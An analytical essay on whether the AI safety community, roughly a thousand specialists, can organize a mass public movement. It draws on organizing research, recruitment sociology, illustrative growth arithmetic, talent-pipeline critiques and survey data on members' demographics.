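# How well the AI safety community's culture suits mass organizing

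## The AI safety community and the meaning of mass organizing

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, with human extinction as the worst case. Roughly a thousand people work on it full time, most of them researchers and policy specialists. Many came to it through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and quantitative reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Others came through the rationalist community, a network around the web forum LessWrong whose members care about clear reasoning and took up the dangers of AI early. "The AI safety community" here means these people and their organizations. For most of its history, the community spoke to AI companies, governments and other experts. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late-2025 article in the AI politics publication Transformer, describes an "inside game"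 in which safety researchers took jobs at the leading AI companies, while others went into government and think tanks.

The public has since begun to pay more attention to AI risk. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, recorded a surge of attention over the following days. Two months later Katja Grace (2026), a researcher best known for surveys of AI experts, proposed a membership group called Firebell in *Memo*. People would join by signing a short declaration that AI gravely endangers humanity and that the situation is an emergency. They would then "make noise", for example by raising the subject at Thanksgiving or ringing bells across a city at eight every evening, and recruit more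 members.

Firebell makes a general question concrete: can a field of about a thousand specialists build and lead a movement of ordinary people, meaning people with no professional tie to AI? If the specialists can't do it alone, they would need experienced organizers from other movements, and how many they need matters. Or they might do more good by leaving mass organizing to others and continuing to focus on influencing officials, executives and experts.

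### Mobilizing, organizing and elite-facing work

People use the word "organizing" for anything from an email petition to a union drive, which causes much of the confusion here. The political scientist Hahrie Han makes a useful distinction between mobilizing and organizing in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), which draws on fieldwork in civic associations. Han defines mobilizing as "strategies intended to activate people already motivated for action". The Commons Library, an online archive for campaigners, adds in its summary of the book that mobilizers usually aim for a numerical target, such as a number of petition signatures or emails to a member of parliament.

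Team Human's *#TeamHuman* campaign, fronted by popular video creators, is an everyday example. Visitors who are already worried about AI read a two-sentence statement on its website calling for a global slowdown of AI through international agreements, and sign it by entering a name, an email address and a postcode. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, takes the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

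Organizing means recruiting people through relationships and developing them into leaders who recruit others. Organizers may be paid or unpaid. The Commons Library gives the example of a local campaign in 2013 to unseat the member of parliament for Indi, a rural Australian electorate. Volunteers held about fifty "kitchen table conversations" with almost five hundred residents in total. They mostly invited people they already knew. Anyone who signed a short statement of values could then campaign more or less as they liked, and the campaign's candidate won. Han found that volunteers in the associations with the most active members also worked together, had a real say in how to reach the goal, and could see how their own tasks contributed to it.

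Organizing is slow. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, speaking in Harvard's *Solving Problems Together*, recalled that the civil rights activist James Lawson spent a year visiting Nashville residents one-on-one to hear their concerns before anyone chose a tactic. Some activities that look like organizing are closer to mobilizing. Han told the Citizens' Climate Lobby, an American volunteer group, that this is true of knocking on doors and phoning voters. A canvasser who collects a promise to vote and then moves to the next house does not develop the people they meet.

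Han told Good Authority, a political science site, that the most active organizations built depth through organizing and breadth through mobilizing. Han doesn't rank one above the other. "Mass organizing" therefore means organizing that continues until it reaches large numbers of people, combined with mobilizing. Firebell is somewhere between organizing and mobilizing. Its members recruit members and can add and vote on ideas for action, which gives them some of the autonomy Han describes. But joining takes only an endorsement, and Grace considers leaderboards that track who brought in the most people. Firebell would become organizing in Han's sense if someone worked to turn those recruits into leaders.

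Elite-facing work means trying to persuade or advise people with direct influence, such as officials, executives and other experts. For example, staff at ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sent unsolicited emails to members of both houses of Parliament asking for meetings. When Ben and Severin, two volunteers who help others write to their MPs, described the campaign in 2025, the staff had spoken to 70 parliamentarians, and 31 had agreed to publicly oppose the development of superintelligence. This kind of work relies on standing. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a political science term for a network of professionals whose recognized expertise gives them a claim to advise on policy. It counts their access to top corporate and political decision-makers among their strengths.

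A letter to the same MP from a worried constituent differs in that its weight comes from a vote. Politicians attend to a constituency, meaning an organized group of voters whose visible support or opposition they have reason to want or fear. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that grew out of effective altruism, argues for building one. Wiblin points out that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but they aren't convinced that it matters more than other issues. In Wiblin's view, insiders can't supply the missing pressure because there are far too few of them and because the point is to show what ordinary people think. Yet the first three actions Wiblin recommends are talking to friends, posting on social media and contacting representatives. A concerned reader can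 do all three alone, which makes them mobilizing rather than organizing. Han's research gives a reason to doubt that people keep such things up, because those who work alone have only the work itself to motivate them.

### Where the community came from and how it renews itself

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about artificial general intelligence as an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically curtail humanity's future. Yudkowsky's institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates from 2000, and he also started LessWrong. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 and closed in 2024. Effective altruism supplied the argument that reducing existential risk is a moral priority for the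 long term, and in 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* translated the philosophers' concerns into five research problems that engineers could work on. Much of this happened outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, researchers avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

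The field stayed small for a long time. In 2022 it had about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. By September 2025 it had about 600 and 500. These rough figures come from a list of 70 technical and 45 non-technical organizations, with staff numbers estimated largely from their websites. They leave out academics who work on the subject without calling it AI safety, and probably many people in China, but include some people who spend only part of their time on catastrophic risk. Technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year. If that continued, there would be around 750 by late 2026.

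The organizations classed as advocacy groups had 79 staff, about 7% of the field, and several of them mainly address officials. PauseAI and Encode, which have local groups or chapters that people can join, had 27 staff in total.

*Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, describes how the field finds new members. An epistemic culture is a group's habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and her colleagues found this culture in web forums, career advising, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and they sketch a typical path. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and chooses a career based on the discussions there. A few years later the former student works at an AI company, building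 language models by day and reading safety papers from the forums in the evening. Forecasting gives people like this shared estimates of how soon the danger might come, and prizes pay them to work on questions the community already thinks important.

People can still enter the field through these channels. The first AI careers listed in 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* are governance and policy, technical research, field-building (bringing more people into the field) and security. Newcomers also apply for fellowships, in which they join a research project under a mentor. In the December 2026 post *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg, an applicant, collected the projects of four such programmes and interpreted them as bets on how to train the next researchers.

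*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study by Ahmed and colleagues to report that close-knit networks and a common jargon give a small group outsized influence on policy. It also reports that the group relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. Neither work is about organizing or supports a verdict on it, but they do suggest that the community can do more than write papers. It takes curious students, surrounds them with committed friends, gives them real work and sends them off to start campus groups of their own, which is close to what Han means by organizing. It has done this successfully for years with people who resemble its existing members, but that doesn't show it could do the same with nurses or retired bus drivers.

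### The groups that have gone to the public

A handful of organizations recur in any discussion of AI safety and the public:

- PauseAI holds protests, hands out leaflets and runs local groups in support of a pause, a halt to the development of more capable general AI systems.
- PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore leads, campaigns for the same thing in the United States and is a separate body.
- Stop AI uses civil disobedience.
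- ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, as ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* states, and besides lobbying it has paid YouTube creators for videos on the subject, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- MIRI, the old research institute, turned from technical work to public advocacy in 2024.
- Encode is an organization of high school and college students that co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.
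- Humans First recruits across party lines with organizers from the American right. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* names among its staff Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, and Spitfire News reports its support for a Florida AI Bill of Rights.

One more arrived in 2026. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US election.

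### Three claims that people run together

Sceptics of mass organizing by the AI safety community tend to make three claims together: the community is bad at organizing, other people are better at it, and the community should therefore do something else. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Whether the community is bad at organizing depends on its record of keeping the people who join its groups, turning some of them into leaders, and having those leaders recruit beyond the founders' friends. Turnout at protests is easier to count but is weaker evidence. Elmore said in 2024, as Transformer reported, that PauseAI US's protests were often very small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". That remark is about people already in the community, whereas a mass movement would consist almost entirely of people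 outside it.

Small crowds have other possible causes too. Waging Nonviolence (2025), a magazine about protest movements, put grievances first among the ingredients of a mass movement and judged that people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it". Money was also short. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field, though Gates has founded one and is asking for donations. The community may also not have tried hard enough to organize. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) suggests that a technical community sounded the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's anxiety into political action. That would be a failure of priorities, and it wouldn't show how skilled the community was at organizing. Even a gifted organizer would have drawn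 small crowds in 2025 with no budget and an indifferent public, so what the groups have done since the surge of September 2026 is a fairer test of their skill.

Showing that organizers from outside the AI safety community are better requires a comparison, ideally between campaigns with similar demands at about the same time. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, an American protest called for 20 October 2026, listed eighteen partner organizations. Only about three were AI groups, and the rest included Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United. Experienced organizers have therefore already taken up AI, but this doesn't show that they do better with it. In London, PauseAI drew around 1,000 people on 21 November, and the climate group Extinction Rebellion and its partner Pull the Plug drew hundreds two weeks later, according to *Extinction Rebellion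 Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Two marches with different demands prove little, but these two don't support the idea that outsiders always draw bigger crowds. The cause also matters, since a union that can draw a large crowd over jobs may or may not be able to draw one for a treaty against superintelligence.

Even if both of the other claims are true, it doesn't follow that the community should do something else. That conclusion depends on comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up the least other valuable work by doing a task, even if someone else would do it better. A mediocre organizer may be the right person for the job if nobody else would organize around extinction, and a brilliant one may still do more by briefing a senator. The choice depends on what an extra person or dollar achieves in each kind of work, whether other movements would press for limits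 on catastrophic risk without the community's help, and whether officials follow expert advice for long when no voters support it. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, one of the results Transformer credits to the inside game, lasted only until President Trump rescinded it.

"Something else" is also vague, since it could include supporting organizers. Specialists who can't organize can still pay organizers, brief them and speak at their meetings. The field also doesn't have to make the same choice for everyone. On the 2025 figures, moving a hundred people into advocacy would more than double the advocacy staff and reduce the staff everywhere else by about a tenth.

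## The skills organizing takes and the skills the community trains

Moving a hundred people into advocacy would help only if they could do the work or learn it quickly. An organizer's work follows a rough sequence, starting with a conversation to find out what someone cares about. Then somebody, ideally someone the newcomer already trusts, invites them to a meeting or event. The newcomer takes on a small task, later a larger responsibility such as running the next event, and eventually trains other people. Organizers skip and repeat steps, but each step requires its own skill, and social scientists have studied most of them.

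### The first conversation and the invitation

Hahrie Han ran field experiments on how organizations approach people online. Han told Good Authority that organizations got more people to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when they behaved a little like a friend. This meant responding to people's own goals, referring to a shared past and an expected future, and inviting people to open up. Many organizations just ask for money or a signature and offer nothing back. The experiments are only indirect evidence about conversations in person, but they suggest that an organizer's main skill at this stage is listening, which someone can be bad at even if they explain AI risk very well.

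Who does the inviting also matters. In *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), the sociologists David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson compared how people had joined a range of religious and political movements. Most had joined through somebody they already knew. Hare Krishna was an exception, recruiting mainly strangers in public places and expecting members to give up much of their outside life. When a movement has links to other groups, each new member has friends and colleagues whom organizers can ask next. A closed movement soon runs out of such people, and the sociologists concluded that it grows more slowly.

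Friends often share opinions, so an existing tie might matter only because it points to people who already agree. Doug McAdam, another sociologist, came closer to separating ties from conviction in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986). He studied Freedom Summer, a 1964 project in which volunteers, most of them white students from the North, went to Mississippi to register Black voters. The work was dangerous, and Klansmen murdered three civil rights workers there that June. McAdam had applications from 720 people who went and 241 who stayed away. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had more civil rights experience, and had more and stronger ties to other participants.

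Milan's *Activism and social linkages* quotes a passage from McAdam's 1988 book *Freedom Summer* that describes the volunteers as "not appreciably more committed" to the project than the no-shows. The passage adds that volunteers still politically active in the 1980s differed from the rest in their organizations and their continued ties to other activists.

All 961 people in the data had applied to go to Mississippi, so they were already unusually committed. McAdam's comparison explains which convinced people act, but not how people become convinced. In McAdam's model, belief also matters because it inclines someone to take part, and past activism and supportive friends then draw the person in. The model is also meant for risky or demanding activism. Signing a statement about AI is neither, and a stranger's request may be enough for that. Running a local group takes up evenings and can embarrass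 people in front of their colleagues, so it is a little more like going to Mississippi.

### Why one invitation may not be enough

A single contact can pass on a disease or news. The sociologist Damon Centola argues that people take up other things only after several people around them have done so, and calls this complex contagion. In *Complex Contagions*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2017) expect anything "costly, difficult, or unfamiliar" to spread this way. One reason is credibility. Doctors in an early study were unlikely to adopt an approved new medical technology until they had seen several colleagues use it. Another is legitimacy, since people fear standing out. Both reasons plausibly apply to someone considering telling the neighbours that AI could kill everyone.

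*Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) describes how Centola tested the idea by recruiting 1,528 people online and placing them in either random or clustered networks. A person's contacts were mostly unconnected to each other in the random networks, but in the clustered ones they were connected, so several of them could reinforce the same message. A health behaviour spread farther and faster in the clustered networks.

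Guilbeault and colleagues also describe a trial in 200 villages in Malawi, where researchers taught selected farmers pit planting, a technique that can raise maize yields in dry areas. The researchers chose the farmers using local knowledge in some villages and a model of complex contagion in others. After three years, the technique hadn't spread at all in 45% of the villages where they relied on local knowledge. Villages where they used the model were 56% more likely to adopt the technique.

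Later work has narrowed the claim. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, built a model in which people have some chance of joining after hearing from one or two contacts and a higher chance once they have heard from enough of them. Clustering makes people more likely to hear from several participants, but it also means that participants reach fewer new people. For example, suppose everyone has six contacts and three linked people already take part. In a random network they reach 14 new people, each of whom hears from one participant. In a clustered network they reach only six, but two of those hear from all three participants and another two hear from two of them.

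If each of the first two contacts has a 20% chance of persuading someone and the third has an 80% chance, the random network gains 2.8 people on average in the first round and the clustered network gains about 2.9. For a more demanding commitment, the first two contacts might have only a 5% chance each, in which case the random network gains 0.7 people and the clustered network gains 1.9.

Wan and colleagues found that, across all the values they tried, clustered networks beat random ones by at least 5% in no more than 22% of cases. The advantage shrank further when people had more contacts or influenced others for longer. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reports a similar result for networks of households in rural China, where adding 10% more ties between random households sped up the spread of a simulated behaviour more than adding 25% more ties between households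 that already had a neighbour in common.

An organizer's approach should depend on the request. It makes sense to seek signatures as widely as possible. But one person's word will rarely be enough to persuade a nurse to start a group at a hospital, so the organizer would do better to talk with several of the nurse's colleagues first. The organizer then has to find a way into the next hospital, because an idea can stay within a tight circle of friends.

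### From a small task to a larger one

The best evidence on what happens after people turn up comes from Han's fieldwork. *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, by a staff member of EA Netherlands, summarizes it. Han spent two years comparing twelve local chapters, six from an environmental association and six from an association of doctors. Han paired chapters that worked on the same issue in similar places with similar recruits, but one chapter in each pair got far more out of its volunteers.

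The starkest difference in the environmental association was that all three high-engagement chapters, and none of the low-engagement ones, held social events with a political purpose, such as dinners and bike rides. Two of the high-engagement chapters also mentioned weekly or monthly phone-banking nights. At one that Han watched, volunteers spent up to half an hour over snacks before calling anybody, and one man stayed after finishing his calls to keep his friends company. The high-engagement chapters also let volunteers plan events. In a low-engagement chapter, a leader named Penny explained that a staff member told activists what to do "so that it's easy for them." Penny meant this kindly, but it left the volunteers with nothing to decide.

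Nearly all the chapters had standing committees, on which people could sit for months without a clear purpose. Two of the high-engagement chapters also formed campaign teams with a definite goal and an end date.

The evidence comes from only twelve chapters, and these habits may partly result from having many active members. Han acknowledges that the weaker chapters held fewer gatherings partly because too few people would have come. Still, the habits match what Han's experiments found about relationships, and a new group could copy them easily.

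Han calls a third kind of activist a "lone wolf", who seeks influence through information such as legal briefs, public comments and research. One of the low-engagement environmental chapters worked this way. Its volunteers were supposed to research policy for decision-makers, but in practice one interested person usually did it alone. The AI safety community is best at similar work. Such research may well influence officials, which Han's comparison didn't measure, but it gives most volunteers nothing to do.

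### How a few leaders become many

The last step, training others, largely determines how fast a movement can grow. Suppose a group starts with 20 organizers. Every half-year, 20% of them leave, and each organizer trains two people, one of whom stays on as an organizer. The total then multiplies by 1.8 every half-year, because 80% of the organizers remain and each of the original organizers has added one. After two years, the group has about 210 organizers. If each organizer instead trains only one person a year, and half of these trainees stay, the total multiplies by an average of 1.05 every half-year, and the group has about 24 organizers after two years.

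More generally, the number of organizers changes each half-year by a factor of (1 − *d*) + *t* × *s*, where *d* is the share of organizers who leave, *t* is the number of people each organizer trains and *s* is the share of trainees who stay. The group grows only when *t* × *s* is larger than *d*.

| Assumptions for each half-year | Multiplier | Organizers after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Two trainees each, half stay, 20% of organizers leave | 1.8 | 210 |
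| The same, but 40% of organizers leave | 1.6 | 131 |
| The same as the first row, but only a quarter of trainees stay | 1.3 | 57 |
| One trainee every second half-year, half stay, 20% of organizers leave | 1.05 | 24 |

The figures are invented, and no group could grow by 80% every half-year for long before running short of willing people. But they do show that an organizer's effort matters most in coaching trainees who stay. In this example, losing twice as many organizers does less damage than losing half of the trainees who would have stayed. A speaker who attracts crowds but never coaches anyone adds nothing to *t*.

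Han told Good Authority that in Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 neighbourhood teams, which brought 2.2 million volunteers into the campaign. That is about 73 volunteers for each leader. At the same ratio, 210 organizers could support some 15,000 volunteers and 24 could support about 1,800. A group concerned with AI would probably do worse, since it has no presidential candidate or election day to work towards.

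### What politicians see

Politicians see a movement's public displays, not its dinners or training sessions. In *Social Movements, 1768–2004* (2004), the sociologist Charles Tilly described four things that movements try to display. Worthiness means that the participants look respectable, for example because clergy or parents with children are among them. They show unity when they carry the same banners and make the same demand. Numbers are the size of a crowd or a petition. Participants show commitment when they visibly put up with hardship or inconvenience, such as by standing in the rain or coming back month after month.

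Mobilizing can supply numbers quickly. Han observed that collecting 1,000 signatures once took weeks on foot, but a well-aimed email can now do it in hours. Because signatures have become so easy to collect, a politician can presumably infer less from them about how voters will behave. Commitment is harder to fake, and the slow steps of organizing produce it. A lawmaker who meets the same six constituents three times in a year has good reason to think they'll remember the issue when they vote. Tilly's list describes how movements present themselves and doesn't measure how much each quality sways a vote, so we can't tell from it whether ten committed constituents outweigh a thousand signatures.

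AI experts can contribute much worthiness because a professor's warning carries authority. But they can't supply numbers, and their commitment may impress a politician less than a bus driver's would, because AI is already their job.

### What the field selects and trains

Most AI safety training is for research. In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, Chris Clay (2025) counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to become researchers. None of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Clay spent about 30 hours on the question and talked to people across the field, who largely agreed that other roles were now more important to recruit for. In an earlier survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism also put leadership, policy expertise and media engagement at the top of the skills they wanted.

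Clay's main worry is that this filters people by research ability. Many people who now do advocacy or run organizations first had to show exceptional promise as researchers, so they are probably working in their second-best skill. Someone slightly too weak for a research fellowship might be outstanding at advocacy, and nobody in the field would find out. Clay also thinks employers treat a research fellowship as proof of shared values, which puts experienced managers from other industries at a disadvantage.

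The imbalance was still there in April 2026. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* estimated that research fellowships would take 2,000 to 2,500 people that year and seven other programmes about 300. Those seven covered journalism, starting new organizations, American policy, European policy, communications and university organizing. Only the last, the Pathfinder Fellowship, is about organizing. It supports people who run student groups, and the vast majority of them still intend to become researchers.

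Some commenters on Clay's post disagreed. One experienced hiring manager said they would choose a former researcher over a business graduate for a management job, because the researcher can learn to manage people but the business graduate would struggle to learn enough technical material to set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed, recalling that they had taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruist organization and all of them dropped out. MATS Research, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, also found a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise newcomers.

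These are good objections if the job is to direct research, but a local organizer doesn't have to choose between research agendas. The civil servant also wrote that technical people can learn to lead if someone gives them steadily larger responsibilities and honest feedback, which is almost exactly how Han's best chapters developed volunteers.

Not everyone in the wider community is a researcher. Of the 2,078 people who answered the 2024 EA Survey, 18.5% gave research as their main career strategy, which made it the most common answer by a small margin. Another 15% were earning to give (taking a paid job in order to donate), and 14% were still deciding. The most engaged respondents were more likely than others to choose research, but also community building and entrepreneurship. The survey covers every cause that effective altruists work on, so it can't show the career strategies of people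 in AI safety specifically. It does suggest that training programmes focus more heavily on research than the people who might enter them do.

New programmes have begun to fill part of the gap. Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that support people entering AI safety, started the three-month Generator Residency in the summer of 2026 to train "generalists", meaning people who can run projects and organizations. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first group. Some supported university groups or ran workshops for professionals who wanted to enter the field, while others became chiefs of staff or built a directory of talent. SPAR, a programme better known for pairing newcomers with research mentors, has added projects in communications and field-building, according to *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them*.

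Most of this work is about recruiting for the field or helping its organizations run. A resident might learn organizing skills such as planning an event, following up with the people who came and putting a promising one in charge of the next. One person who runs AI safety courses wrote that the team found many of its best people by watching which volunteers got things done, and that it now holds volunteer days partly to do this. Union organizers use a similar method. As in the campus groups, though, the volunteers mostly practise on people who might join the field.

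The field's protest groups come closest to training organizers of the general public. PauseAI held a conference in 2025 where dozens of volunteers trained in advocacy and organizing, handed out leaflets and held a protest. When PauseAI's German chapter starts a group in a new town, a volunteer who works full time on local groups plans the first event with people there, travels to the town and helps them publicize it. The group then joins a monthly call with others, and the national chapter makes sure the group can survive if its leader leaves. In practice this is an apprenticeship covering every step from the small task onwards.

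### What volunteers learned in a year

*AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* reports that several participants in a discussion of generalist careers thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles in weeks. The professional judgment and outside relationships that senior roles require take years, sometimes decades, to develop. People who take part in such a discussion might be optimistic about outsiders, but if they are right, teaching an organizer about AI is much quicker than turning an AI researcher into a seasoned organizer. But a campaign doesn't need every local leader to be seasoned, and beginners can learn some of the work much sooner.

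PauseAI's Australian chapter has several such beginners. One co-founder, a maths teacher who had no political connections, started contacting politicians in early 2025 and found that writing to them directly got meetings. Another co-founder, who works in IT automation, took about six hours to write a first email to a politician. At the meeting that followed, a staff member said that AI wasn't the politician's department and that no constituent had ever raised it, and the co-founder left "confused and demoralised".

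A year later, the chapter gives newcomers sample emails and compares the replies they get. An experienced volunteer can go with someone to their first meeting or talk it over afterwards. A supporter in Tasmania wrote one letter, was offered a meeting and asked the maths teacher to go instead. The volunteer from IT still feels unsuited to advocacy in temperament and skill, but now helps others through the stage that was so discouraging.

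A software developer in another chapter learned about the dangers of advanced AI from podcasts in 2025. In January 2026, a recorded talk from a PauseAI conference persuaded the developer to act. The developer joined online meetings, then went to a conference in Brussels in February and met other worried people in person for the first time. By March the developer had quit work to volunteer full time. No friend first invited the developer, which is an exception to the pattern that Snow and his co-authors found. But the developer's commitment grew quickly once there were people to share it with, much as McAdam would expect.

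All of these volunteers were writing publicly while PauseAI was asking for donations, and people who tried advocacy and gave up rarely write about it, so we can't tell from these accounts what share of recruits would learn as much. The accounts are more convincing evidence that the basic tasks don't require unusual talent, because the writers are frank about how badly they began.

The accounts also cover some skills better than others. Volunteers seem able to learn to write to a politician, prepare for a meeting and run a small event within months, particularly with help from someone more experienced. Coaching comes later, since volunteers first need some experience to pass on. Listening to people who don't share the community's assumptions is harder to judge, because the Australians mostly describe talking to politicians. The Tasmanian's decision to send someone else got the meeting done,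 but Han's research suggests that taking the Tasmanian along would have done more to produce another advocate.

Growth depends heavily on how long people take to learn. In the first row of the table, trainees are ready to train others after half a year. If they need a full year, and nothing else changes, 20 organizers become about 67 after two years instead of 210. The volunteer from IT took roughly a year to get from a first email to helping other beginners.

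## Who belongs to the community and whom it can reach

Even volunteers who have learned to hold a good first conversation usually start with friends, relatives and colleagues. People tend to know others who resemble them, which sociologists call homophily. Where homophily is strong, a community of young programmers will mostly invite other young programmers, even if it wants to reach people in other jobs, such as nurses.

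### What surveys of members found

Nobody keeps a membership list for the AI safety community, but several surveys cover groups that overlap with it. One is the 2024 EA Survey, which also includes people outside AI safety. Of its 2,078 respondents, 68.8% were men and 75% were white, and the median age was 31. About 70% leaned left and 4.5% leaned right, and most of the rest were centrist or libertarian. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the top 25. Nearly half were vegetarian or vegan.

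Technical researchers were even less varied. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported on a survey of about 125 people who worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. They wrote that 84% were men and that men outnumbered women by about nine to one. Both figures can be right if about 9% were women and another 7% gave a different answer or none. Slightly more than half of the researchers called themselves progressive, and only four called themselves conservative.

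A volunteer's survey of LessWrong users received 279 responses in late 2024. More than half of the respondents worked or studied in computing, about 78% were atheists, and 83% had no children.

| | Effective altruists | Alignment researchers | LessWrong users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,078 | about 125 | 279 |
| Men | 69% | 84% | 81% |
| Women | 26% | about 9% | 12% |
| Age | median 31 | most under 30 | median 31 |
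| Conservative or right-leaning | 4.5% | about 3% | 5% |

*The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares rationalists with respondents to a long-running study of American adults. In 2024, 70.3% of those respondents were white, not far below the 75% among effective altruists. The difference is larger for Black respondents, who made up 17.6% of the American sample, but only four of 271 LessWrong users described themselves as Black. The comparison is rough because about half of the LessWrong users lived outside the United States.

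According to the same post, readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, are 37.6 years old on average, compared with 50.0 for American adults. The post's author relied heavily on AI-written code and urges caution about the analysis.

### What self-selected samples can show

Everyone in the three samples of members chose to take part. The EA Survey team says that nobody knows effective altruism's true make-up, and suspects that less engaged people are less likely to respond. LessWrong's survey had 3,083 respondents in 2016 and 558 in 2023, so a change between years may only reflect differences in advertising. Berg and colleagues recruited the researchers in their sample by posting on LessWrong, which one critic thought would attract junior people with time to spare. Berg and colleagues replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been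 doing it for more than a year.

Samples like these can't reliably show small differences. The share of men in the EA Survey rose from 66.2% in 2022 to 68.8% in 2024, which could easily be due to who happened to answer. But the samples can support a large difference if only an implausible response bias could produce it. If effective altruism really had equal numbers of men and women, men would have to be 2.6 times as likely as women to fill in the survey to produce its results. If it had equal numbers of people on the left and the right, those on the left would have to be nearly 16 times as likely to respond. A political bias that large is very hard to believe. The imbalance between men and women is a little less certain from this survey alone, though the other two also found more men than women.

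A more serious gap for judging organizing is that the surveys cover effective altruists, researchers and forum users, who may differ from the volunteers who run local protest groups. PauseAI's Australian chapter, for example, has a maths teacher among its founders. There is little evidence on who attends protests, and it isn't encouraging. Transformer described the crowd at a San Francisco protest in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white.

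### How many outsiders the members know

By a rough estimate, personal invitations from the field's full-time workers could reach about 50,000 outsiders, or roughly 0.015% of the US population even if all of them live there. This assumes that each of the 1,100 or so workers has 150 contacts, for a total of 165,000 ties, and that 70% of those ties are to other people in the field or to outsiders already counted.

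Although 50,000 people is a small number for a country, it is plenty to start with. If 2% of them joined, the movement would gain about 1,000 members. Further growth would depend on whom the new members know. If each person has *k* contacts and the movement already reaches a share *o* of them, each recruit brings *k* × (1 − *o*) new contacts. Recruitment keeps growing if, on average, more than one of each recruit's new contacts joins. With 150 contacts and 70% overlap, each recruit brings 45 new contacts, so more than one in 45 has to join.

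| Overlap | Outsiders the first 1,100 people know | New contacts for each recruit | Share who must join for growth to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82,500 | 75 | 1.3% |
| 70% | 49,500 | 45 | 2.2% |
| 90% | 16,500 | 15 | 6.7% |

These figures are only illustrations, but they show how homophily makes recruiting harder. A group whose recruits all know one another has to be about five times as persuasive as a group with 50% overlap. Some overlap helps with demanding requests, such as running a local group, because people may want to hear from several friends before they agree. But a movement still needs a supply of recruits who know people no other member knows.

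Relatives tend to differ from each other more than colleagues do. A 31-year-old programmer may work mostly with other programmers in their thirties, but probably also has a mother, an uncle and a few cousins in other lines of work. Families almost always include people of different ages and sexes, and often people with different education and politics. Katja Grace's suggestion that Firebell members raise the subject at Thanksgiving therefore has merit, although it would reach only a few people per member.

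People also don't have to know a member to join. Only about 13% of the LessWrong users in the 2024 survey found the site through a friend. More came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long online novel by Yudkowsky (22%), or through a link on Astral Codex Ten or its predecessor (17%). Most movements that sociologists have studied relied far more on personal ties.

Writing can reach people with no connection to the field. John Sherman, a television and video producer in Baltimore, told Transformer that he knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* in 2023. Sherman now runs a nonprofit that tries to explain extinction risk to ordinary people. But a magazine article draws in different people than a fan novel of several hundred thousand words does, and the community has relied more on works like the novel.

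### Who worries about AI

The people most worried about AI are in several ways the opposite of the people who work on its dangers. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) summarizes Pew Research Center surveys in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. This view was especially common among women, older adults, people with less education and people who used the internet less often.

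More recent American data show the same difference between the sexes. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) found that women and men now use chatbots at similar rates, though men use them more often, and that women are more sceptical of AI's effect on their lives. The data come from Pew interviews with 5,119 American adults in February 2026 (*Pew finds women more skeptical of AI despite similar chatbot use*, 2026). In a Californian survey (discussed in Carnegie Endowment, 2025), 36% of men but 18% of women expected AI to improve the state's economy. Women were also more likely to answer "don't know" to questions about the economy and work, so part of that gap is uncertainty rather than opposition.

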